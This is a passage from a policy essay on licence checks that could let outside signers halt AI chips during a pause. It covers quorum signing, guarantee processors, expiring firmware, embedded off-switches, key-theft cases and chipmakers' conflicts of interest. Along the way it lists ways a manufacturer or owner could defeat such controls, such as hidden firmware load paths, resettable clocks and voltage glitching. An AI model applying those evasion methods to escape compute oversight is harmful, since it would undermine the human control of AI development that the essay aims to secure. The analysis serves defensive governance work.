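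Petrie and Aarne would allow the number of required signatures to vary by update. A change to one setting within an agreed range might need a small majority, and a change to the whole system a supermajority. An update can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required (k), so if every update followed a 3-of-5 rule, any three signers could remove the other two. A careful design would require more signatures for changes to the list than for ordinary fixes.

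Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block an update by itself, but it actually needs n − k + 1. If an update requires seven of ten votes, a state that withholds three leaves seven, and the update passes. Aarne and Petrie add that some large multinational companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

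### A separate guarantee processor

A quorum is easier to enforce on a device that the chipmaker doesn't control. In the flexHEG design, that device is the guarantee processor, which runs the checks, controls whether the AI chip may continue, and has its own rule for updates. Because it is small and doesn't need to be fast, its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

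The processor needs a way to stop the chip even if the chip's own firmware interferes. Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the AI chip. Because the interlock can treat the chip as a black box, new firmware from the chipmaker can't switch it off from inside the chip.

The interlock could go in the network interface controller, the part that connects each AI chip to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre operators can sometimes replace this part without the chipmaker redesigning anything. Nvidia makes the ConnectX controllers that Petrie and Aarne use as an example, so repurposing those would leave Nvidia in charge of both the chips and the interlock. They note that Amazon fits its own controllers to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so using those would put the owner of the chips in charge of the device meant to restrain it. Either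 company could supply the interlock only if outsiders controlled the updates.

A controller on the network also may not cover everything that goes into the chip. A determined owner might disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip, so the design puts the parts in a sealed casing. The strictest version would destroy the chip if someone broke in. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best available casings, though they can't say what it would cost per chip.

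Rival governments might not trust any single maker of guarantee processors, so one proposal is to fit each chip with three from different manufacturers and follow the majority. Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter variant for two hostile blocs, in which each supplies one processor and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both designs work like k-of-n signing, with processors in place of signers. Under the 2-of-2 rule, neither bloc's supplier could secretly let a chip run, but either could halt every chip that contained its processor. Under the majority rule, two of the three suppliers would have to cooperate to do either.

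Aarne and Petrie say the extra security might raise the overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. They reject the cheaper idea of letting one bloc build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because the builder could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism that lets it shut those chips down.

### Firmware that expires

Requiring several signatures prevents a company from loosening the rules, but it doesn't make an owner install tighter ones. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, each firmware version expires after perhaps three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device locks.

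A related method puts a minimum firmware version in each operating licence instead of giving the firmware an expiry date. A chip with older firmware can't use the licence. Owners could then ignore an update only until their current licence ran out, so a three-month licence would allow a delay of up to three months.

Firmware expiry helps a panel of signers, but it is dangerous when a single company signs the firmware. Expiry would let the company stop every chip by withholding the next version, even if all n official signers wanted the chips to run. The company could still keep chips running against the signers' wishes by removing the licence check. Anyone proposing expiring firmware should therefore require the quorum for updates before adding expiry, or at least introduce both together.

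Even with a quorum, an approver may refuse to sign until the others give way. If every approver must sign each new version, one refusal at the end of the three months locks the whole system. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the life of the current version. If any single approver can grant the extension, none can force concessions by refusing, but one can secretly extend the old version for its own data centres after everyone has agreed on stricter rules. If two out of three must agree, an approver needs a partner to do this, but two approvers can threaten to shut down the third.

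Expired chips could also fall back to a limited mode that runs small jobs but can't train frontier models, which would make a deadlock less disruptive. Aarne and Petrie think this mode would be technically very hard to provide in early versions. If the fallback were permanent, nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the chip owners' cooperation.

### Serial numbers and public logs

The secret extension is double signing, in which a signer approves one version in public and a conflicting one in private. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that adds a serial number or a time to everything it signs and will not sign conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

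The idea would work on a chipmaker's key as well as a government's, provided the key is generated inside the device and never leaves it. A company that kept a copy elsewhere could use it to sign whatever it wanted. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that a signature is enough to prove that someone signed an update, but proving that someone did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

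A public log would make secret firmware versions useless, so no one would need to prove that a company had signed none. Chips would load only firmware whose digest appeared in the log, which anyone could read. Web browsers already do something similar with website certificates. If a chipmaker signed a special version for one customer, it would have to publish the digest, and people would ask what the version was for.

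A log exposes an exemption but doesn't prevent it. In a pause of one or two years, exposure within days might make a company hesitate, but a government that had ordered the exemption might not care. A log also doesn't help if the exemption is in the version that everybody installs, unless outsiders can read the source code. A chip with no network connection can't read the log, so it would need a signed statement that the log contains the digest. Several independent parties would have to sign the statement so that one log operator couldn't vouch for an entry that doesn't exist.

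The chip's check for the log entry would also have to sit below anything the chipmaker can update alone.

### Off-switches in the circuit

Moving the authorization check entirely out of firmware limits a chipmaker's power after the sale more than any other remedy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, which works only while the block has permission.

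A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then deducts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

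Each block would need at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Having so many blocks defends against physical attack. An owner can sometimes bypass a single check by disturbing the chip's voltage as it verifies a signature, but would have to do this to thousands of circuits without damaging the logic next to them.

The authorizer's public key is part of the circuit, so no firmware update can replace it, even one signed by the chipmaker. The chipmaker's firmware might still carry the random numbers out and the licences back in, so a bad update could cut off the supply of licences. An owner could avoid this by refusing the update.

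Because the key is fixed, no one can make the chips reject stolen private keys if thieves obtain enough of them to sign licences. If the signers lose every copy of their keys, the chips stop working permanently. Petrie proposes a quorum, backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would limit the damage but give the signers more keys to look after.

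Embedded off-switches also don't fit Buterin's plan very well. Each licence is valid only for one random number from one block, so signers could refuse a particular customer's requests. A single weekly signature for all devices would be simpler, but a block that loses all its data at power-off couldn't distinguish this week's signature from last week's. To use a weekly signature with an embedded off-switch, the chip would probably also need a trustworthy clock or secure memory.

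Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day. Each required signer would therefore have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials would need automated servers to sign at that rate, and whoever ran those servers could also become a de facto key holder.

### What still depends on the manufacturer

All of these remedies restrict what a company can do after it sells a chip, but not what it can put into the chip beforehand.

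| Remedy | How a dishonest manufacturer could still defeat it |
|---|---|
| Updates that need several signers | Include a hidden second way to load firmware that skips the count |
| Separate guarantee processor | Leave a route into the AI chip that avoids the interlock |
| Expiring firmware | Build a clock that a secret command resets |
| Double-signing protection | Make a signing device that releases its private key |
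| Public log of firmware | Include a hidden second way to load firmware that skips the log |
| Embedded off-switches | Add an extra public key to the circuit, or leave enough of the chip outside the blocks' control |

For the guarantee processor and the signing device, the manufacturer in the table could be a different firm from the AI chip's designer, which would spread the trust across more than one firm. Embedded off-switches have to be part of the AI chip, so the chipmaker would be closely involved in designing a circuit meant to constrain the chipmaker itself. Petrie says outsiders' trust in these off-switches would depend on detailed investigation of their design, their manufacturing and how the keys get into the chip.

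Inspectors can check production by taking finished chips at random and comparing them with the approved design. If they test a fraction p of the output and n of the chips are compromised, they will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie use the example of sampling one chip in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised chips is 63%. It falls to about 10% if there are 100 compromised chips and rises above 99% if there are 5,000. A company that secretly built a data centre's worth of exempt chips, perhaps 100,000, would therefore almost certainly have one of them sampled. Aarne and Petrie also want buyers to receive chips at random, because a cheat would find it hard to steer the compromised ones to a chosen customer.

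Inspectors can compare a chip with known ones, or remove its layers and scan the circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests scanning only selected parts, such as the security module, to save time. But if the approved design contains a flaw, every sampled chip will match it. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They think such a weakness would be much harder to hide in a design that mutually suspicious countries work out together, with a reason for each choice. The 2024 memo that launched flexHEG did not cover the security of the assembly chain, though later reports address production.

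The stronger remedies would also take the longest to deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to deployment and places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would replace older ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts work. If work began in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts might be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to add.

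A licence scheme introduced before then would probably run on firmware that one company signs for each family of chips. Inspectors could still watch for exemptions without relying on that company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions electricity meters as one way to confirm that approved firmware has been running continuously. During a pause, the meter readings would be even easier to interpret, because a large data centre that is supposed to be idle should use very little power.

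## Check whether the companies can do the job

A chipmaker's competence matters even if it never holds an authorization key, because the first licence schemes would depend on its firmware. It would need to build the licence check and guard its signing key. If it held an authorization key, it would also have to judge when to withhold a signature. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the other two.

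### How long the work would take

The most optimistic estimate is Petrie's, at three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. He thought a licence check was probably simpler than a restriction Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what the chip is working on. He called the estimate rough, since the details of the chips' design aren't public. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for a harder job, building hardware that still enforces the licence when a well-equipped owner attacks it.

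Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate longer times than Petrie does, even for firmware. Their figures cover both designing and deploying a mechanism. They assume political will on the scale of the US response to 9/11, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

| What the builders would deliver | Estimate | Source |
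|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware, proof of concept | 3 months | Petrie |
| Licence check in firmware, sturdier version | 6 months | Petrie |
| Firmware licences in use on current chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Hardened security hardware | 18 months–4 years | CNAS |
| Guarantee hardware in all leading chip designs | 1–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| flexHEG, fitted to existing or new chips | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |

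These estimates are not fully independent. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so he or Petrie contributed to four of the six rows, and Scher and Thiergart cite both men's work. Ansari's April 2026 review is newer, but it repeats the CNAS range and the CNAS team's estimate of four more years for wide deployment. It rates on-chip metering, which counts the computing a chip does, as plausible but without a working prototype. More than two years after the CNAS estimate, there was little public sign that the work had started.

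None of the estimates comes from a chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design timelines, and they cite reports that a major change takes about three years from design to rollout. Anyone considering a company for this job should ask for its schedule, because outsiders don't have enough information to estimate it well.

It would be very difficult to build the mechanisms without the companies. Firmware changes need the chip designer's signature and knowledge of a closed design, though other firms make some of the components on each accelerator and could change those components' firmware. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government give Nvidia a defence contract to develop the mechanisms and use the Defense Production Act to make the company put that work first. The paper's reasoning is that Nvidia employs some of the best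 chip designers in the world.

### Commercial security designs

Aarne and Petrie doubt that security features designed for ordinary customers would be good enough for an international agreement. Manufacturers build these features tightly into their proprietary processors, so a government could not easily tell another manufacturer to copy only the security part. Chip companies also rush to release products before their competitors and usually compromise on testing as a result. Buyers rarely know enough to notice, so a weak design does little to hurt sales.

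Commercial chip designers also plan for weaker attackers than a licence check might face. Much chip security exists to protect a user's data from outsiders, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. With a licence check, the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip for years. The paper calls for researchers to retest existing components under that assumption, but says this may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation.

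Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware mistake once they have made the chip, although they can repair some firmware flaws. A mistake could also stop honest customers' chips from working. Petrie raises this risk for his embedded off-switches, but says that chip designers already have techniques for controlling it in the other blocks on a chip, so the chipmakers' experience counts in their favour here.

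Most of these objections concern products that companies built for another purpose, and the same engineers could probably meet a stricter specification if someone paid for the extra time. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open-source designs such as Caliptra. Petrie would have outsiders review the design and try to break it, because a chipmaker would prioritize keeping costs low and not disrupting customers. He also suggests making chipmakers pay rewards to researchers who find flaws, which would give the companies a reason to build the design well.

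### The mining limiter

Nvidia's 2021 restriction on gaming cards is the best-known test of whether the company can keep a limit in place on chips it has sold. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that gamers wanted. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that the new RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would mine Ethereum at about half speed (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

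The limiter lasted about three weeks. In mid-March, Nvidia posted a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiter, and two news sites found that cards using it mined at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia as saying the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* pointed out that Nvidia had relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, and that Nvidia itself had then released the driver that bypassed the limiter.

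Nvidia reinstated the limiter in a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. Only cards shipped from mid-May required the new driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), so the fix did little about cards already sold. The improved limiter held up better, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

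The March 2021 driver came from Nvidia itself, so it would have passed a check that it was genuine. Engineers developing a licence check will also need versions with the check turned off, and just one of these with a valid signature could do the same damage. The usual precaution is to sign test versions with a separate key that only laboratory chips accept. An assessor should ask whether the company does this, and who has to approve a release.

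The limiter is weak evidence about how well Nvidia could protect an operating licence. It was partly ordinary driver software on a consumer product, and a leak caused Nvidia some embarrassment. Petrie is probably right that a licence check would be simpler to write, but that would not have prevented this failure, which came from careless publishing.

### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' login details and company information. The leaked files included two code-signing certificates and their private keys, which Nvidia had used to mark Windows software as its own. Researchers soon found malware signed with them. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions for old drivers.

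Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its cards, a restriction that had cost miners some income. An authorization key that could stop most of the world's AI chips would attract much stronger attackers, including governments.

There is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the key that signs Nvidia's GPU firmware. Nvidia may have guarded that key better than the private keys for its expired certificates, which it could have destroyed but left where an intruder could copy them. Organisations normally keep important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. An outside auditor should confirm that the firmware signing key has never existed outside such a module.

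In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at about 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. At the time, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

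Companies don't always discover or disclose thefts, so nobody can reliably estimate the annual risk from these cases. But the cases do show that the invented 2% yearly chance of theft in the earlier comparison of quorums is not absurd, even for a rich and technically capable firm.

### Microsoft and PC Secure Boot

Microsoft has the longest experience with a job like this. Since 2012, most new PCs have come with Microsoft's certificates in their firmware. When Secure Boot is on, these PCs start only software signed with a trusted key. Microsoft signs its own Windows startup files and those of other companies, including the small program that many versions of Linux use to start. O'Gara and colleagues treat chip licensing as closely related to Secure Boot, because a PC that rejects its startup software doesn't start.

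The arrangement has worked on hundreds of millions of machines, and Microsoft's competitors depend on it. But owners can turn Secure Boot off on most PCs, so a wrong decision by Microsoft is usually just an inconvenience. An AI chip with a licence check could not let its owner turn the check off.

Replacing the keys has taken years. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and they were due to expire in June and October 2026. It created replacements in 2023 and began offering them through Windows updates in 2024. Some PCs first needed new firmware from their manufacturers, so Microsoft could not finish the job alone. A PC with only the old certificates still starts, but it can't receive some later security fixes for the startup process. By contrast, AI chips that need a weekly licence would stop within a week if the key behind the licence expired and its replacement was late.

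Withdrawing a signature has also been difficult. In 2023, researchers described malware called BlackLotus, which got past Secure Boot by using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier. This worked because the old, flawed files still had valid signatures. Microsoft could have revoked them at once, but when it began blocking them in May 2023, it left the block off by default because it would also have stopped customers' legitimate recovery disks from working. A company asked to halt AI chips would face the same pressure to avoid disrupting customers, on a far larger scale.

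### What a public body could take over

Chipmakers already sign firmware for millions of AI chips, which no public body does. They have factories that put secrets into chips, servers that distribute updates and engineers who can repair a faulty release. Nvidia took about two months to replace its broken limiter. A new international agency would have no track record to examine, and it would make mistakes, probably including some that the companies made years ago.

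The companies' advantage is much smaller in guarding keys than in building chips. Well over a hundred governments sign the data on their passport chips, and border officers in other countries check those signatures. Since 2010, the non-profit ICANN has guarded the top key in the system that authenticates internet names. It uses the key about four times a year in filmed ceremonies, with several people present so that no one can use it alone. Neither example involves firmware, but both show that organisations outside the chip industry can learn to look after a key.

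The number of signatures would not be a serious obstacle either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One licence per chip per week would require

20,200,000 ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 33 signatures a second

from each required signer, which ordinary signing equipment can manage. Buterin's scheme would need only one signature a week from each body.

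Knowing who has the chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. A chipmaker's sales records would probably identify some of the untraced owners, which is a good reason to require the company to share them with whoever issues chip-specific licences. The company could do that without holding an authorization key.

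### What the companies can see

When Microsoft decides whether to sign a PC startup program, it applies a rule about whether the program is safe to load, and it can examine the program itself. It doesn't need to know what the PC's owner will do afterwards. The holder of a weekly AI key would need evidence to judge whether anything happening on the world's AI chips was dangerous enough to justify stopping the chips.

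A chipmaker has little of the evidence it would need for this job. It knows its direct customers, but many chips pass through server makers and resellers. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, describes recent US smuggling prosecutions, including an indictment alleging that false end-user paperwork was used to send more than $300 million of servers to China. Investigators reconstructed these cases months or years later from shipping and payment records, while "the chips themselves reported nothing." Monitoring tools such as Fleet Intelligence also would not show a chipmaker what an AI model is doing.

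Cloud providers see much more. Ansari says they already record, for billing and fraud detection, which chips a customer used and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. Software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A provider also can't see computing that the customer does elsewhere.

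Even an accurate classifier would be a poor basis for stopping chips, because dangerous jobs are presumably rare. Suppose a classifier could tell whether a job was dangerous with 95% accuracy, which is much harder than telling whether it was AI training. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were dangerous, it would flag 9.5 of them on average, along with about 500 of the other 9,990, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct. A provider could use such flags to decide which customers to question, but would need other evidence before cutting anyone off.

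Even a closer look at the computation would not always show whether its purpose is harmful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of someone using a chip to look for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculation can be the same whether the person wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

A provider can depend on outsiders to learn how customers use its services. In 2025, Microsoft disabled services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after *The Guardian* reported on the unit's surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's own review relied on business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because its privacy commitments kept it from looking at the customer's data. The company acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get itself.

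| Party | Evidence it already has | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Sales records and, from some customers, readings from monitoring tools | What the chips compute and how the resulting models behave |
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, chip use, network and power records | The purpose of the work and how the resulting models behave |
| AI developer | Training records, test results and logs of its models in use | Evidence about other developers' models, and someone to check its own account |
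| Public evaluator | Whatever developers share or the law requires | Access to the models, and early warning of incidents |

Evidence that a soft pause is needed would therefore have to come mainly from AI developers, and from evaluators with enough access to check the developers' claims. The warning signs that would trigger Buterin's pause would probably appear first in a developer's logs. A company that designs chips, rents them out and trains models on them, as Google does, would have more evidence than any other key holder, but mostly about its own models.

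Petrie would have chip owners send their information straight to the regulator. O'Gara and colleagues call how to issue licences primarily a policy question. If a company holds an authorization key, the designers have to decide what it should do when the evaluators report a danger. A company that must always follow their verdict adds no independent judgment, although an attacker would have to steal one more key. If the company can disagree, it needs to see the evidence and employ people who can assess it, which no chipmaker now has a commercial reason to do.

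## Check for conflicts of interest

A company with good evidence and expert staff might still sign an authorization it should refuse, because refusing would cost it money. It might also withhold a justified authorization if stopping the chips would hurt a competitor.

### What a refusal would cost

In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Customers have already paid for the chips they are using, so a refused signature would not take that money back. Nvidia would lose new sales, because few customers would buy chips that they couldn't run. If a soft pause ended all data-centre sales, the loss in one year at the July quarter's rate would be

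4 × $89 billion = $356 billion,

and twice that over two years. The estimate is crude. Some customers would only postpone their orders, but Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, and a pause would also cost it any further growth.

Nvidia also owns shares in companies it would be stopping. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it put $30 billion into a funding round for OpenAI. Both developers also use large numbers of Nvidia chips, so a halt would reduce Nvidia's sales as well as the value of its investments.

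In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. It is hard to predict how a pause would affect Hugging Face. Developers would have fewer new models to post, but if consumer hardware stayed exempt, people might download more of the small models that run on it. The purchase also creates a different kind of conflict, because if a dangerous model were on Hugging Face, Nvidia would be judging a model that its own website distributed.

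Cloud providers would lose money sooner than chipmakers. Most of their customers pay for computing as they use it, so that income would stop almost immediately, while the providers would still have to pay for their buildings and debts. The largest providers also have stakes in AI developers. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

| Company | What it would lose by refusing | What it might gain |
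|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | New chip sales; value of its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Little |
| Google | Cloud rent, TPU sales and its own AI services; value of its stake in Anthropic | A better position for its Gemini models, if rivals suffered more |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud rent and their own AI services; value of their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Time for their own models to catch up |
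| A firm that only rents out chips | Nearly all its income | Little |

### When a halt would help the key holder

Google rents computing to Anthropic, sells it TPUs and competes with it. If Google could issue chip-specific licences, it could delay a rival's and cite a safety concern that outsiders couldn't check. A signature that covers every device would make this harder, because Google would have to stop its own chips too. But a universal halt would hurt some companies more than others. Google could rely on advertising revenue for a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI services. A company that had just finished training its best model might also welcome a pause that caught its competitors halfway through training theirs.

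The debate over selling chips to China shows how hard it is to separate a safety argument from a commercial one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that not selling them was the right strategy, while Nvidia argues that a total ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Each may be sincere, and either could be right, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want those chips, and Nvidia wants to sell them.

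The damage a biased signer can do depends on the quorum. Suppose the chips need signatures from k of n keyholders to keep running, and one keyholder is a company whose interests are so strong that it always signs. Stopping the chips then requires n − k + 1 of the other n − 1 signers to refuse. If the company always refuses, only n − k of the others need to refuse.

| Rule | Other signers who must refuse if the company always signs | Other signers who must refuse if the company always refuses |
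|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 of 2 | None |
| 2-of-3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 6-of-9 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, a company that always signed would do little harm, because either of the other signers could still stop the chips. But a company that wanted to hurt its rivals could stop the chips by itself by refusing to sign. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that company would need another signer to refuse too, but a company that always signed would be a bigger problem, because the chips would stop only if both of the other signers refused.

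Stepping aside, the usual response to a conflict of interest, doesn't work well for a key holder because not signing has the same effect as refusing. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips would stop. The designers could let the remaining signers drop the conflicted signer and lower the quorum, but those signers could then use the same procedure to remove someone who disagreed with them.

### Why Petrie would keep chipmakers out of the decision

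Petrie would keep chipmakers out of licensing decisions because they may have a conflict of interest. For example, a company would get bad publicity from denying a licence. He was writing about export controls, where a refusal affects one customer at a time. A soft pause would mean refusing nearly all customers at once, so his argument is stronger for a pause than for export controls.

He also sees a commercial reason for chipmakers to build the licence check, since it might let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. In 2025, Nvidia told investors that China's AI market, which it put at $50 billion, was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times. That $50 billion is about 14% of Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue for the July quarter. A chipmaker hoping to enter such a market would have good reason to build the check quickly and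 well enough to satisfy regulators. Once the market was open, it would also have a commercial reason to approve licences generously.

### Location tracking and the dispute over feasibility

A company's response to a proposed limit on its chips is some evidence of how it would behave if it held a key. Location tracking is the best recent case because Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "potentially infeasible".

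Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relayed his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical talks that of course they could comply. He said they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

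Both accounts could be true. The association speaks for many companies, and a requirement that is easy for Nvidia might be hard for a smaller designer. Foster wants his bill to pass, and he was recalling a spoken answer. The exact wording of the question matters because it is much easier to confirm which country a cooperative customer's chips are in than to find a smuggled chip whose owner won't reply.

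Even so, the other evidence favours Foster's account, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence about three months before the association's letter, and the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip, Infobae reports, and neither needs new technology. Eight months after the letter, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud firms and promised to check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

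Nvidia had a commercial reason to resist tracking. The Chinese government had already reacted badly to the suspicion that Nvidia's chips contained tracking hardware, and the Tom's Hardware article *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* pointed out that a legal requirement to add it could hurt the company's sales in China.

The same argument may soon start over operating licences. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate and must verify it before connecting. Lawmakers would then ask the chipmakers whether this is feasible, and independent estimates, which range from three months to five years, are too far apart to settle that question. An assessor would learn more by asking each chip designer separately, in writing, for a price and a delivery date, since a company that quotes a price has admitted it can do the work. A trade association lets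 its members object without any of them putting its name to a technical claim.

### Nvidia's denials of smuggling

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, and its board reinstated him on 23 November. Articles published between those dates, including Infobae's, describe him as having left. He was chief executive again when he testified to Congress in the first week of December about how the company's chips had reached China.

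Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was once certain that the company's chips weren't being diverted to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In 2025, while lobbying for permission to sell there, he reportedly told lawmakers that customers knew diversion was illegal and "monitor themselves very carefully". In March 2026, after an indictment over alleged smuggling of servers made by the American firm Super Micro, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Commerce Secretary that statements like this were "materially false or misleading". Nvidia denied knowing about the scheme.

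Tom's Hardware asked how Nvidia could have failed to notice the smuggling, given that its software can estimate a GPU's location. This is weak evidence that Nvidia knew, because a smuggler would not install the software.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, is a more troubling case. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the company's "no sell" list. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had learned about the listing "sometime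 later".

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved in court that it diverted anything. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department barred the company from buying advanced technology without a US licence, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Around the same time, a Bloomberg investigation found servers in a Shanghai data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow in China. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

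Nvidia's position has shifted as the evidence has grown. In October 2026 it called the known diversion "insignificant" and tiny compared with the capacity China already had. On 1 December Huang told House members that some American chips had been diverted, though Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang didn't specify that they were Nvidia's. Two days later Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

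He attributes this to Nvidia having little visibility beyond its direct customers, the computer makers. Nvidia did sometimes look further. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* describes a visit to a data centre in Malaysia in connection with Megaspeed, after which Nvidia suspended shipments because it wasn't allowed to open certain boxes.

This counts partly in Nvidia's favour. It refused to supply a valuable customer on suspicion alone, which is roughly what a key holder would have to do. But its chief executive then gave the public an assurance that his general counsel's decision cast doubt on. If Huang knew about the listing, Nvidia's interest in selling to China may have influenced what he said. If he didn't, the company had no reliable way to get a serious warning about a customer to him. Lawmakers who questioned Teter said afterwards that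 he had contradicted Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia had probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company".

### Foreign influence on the people who hold the key

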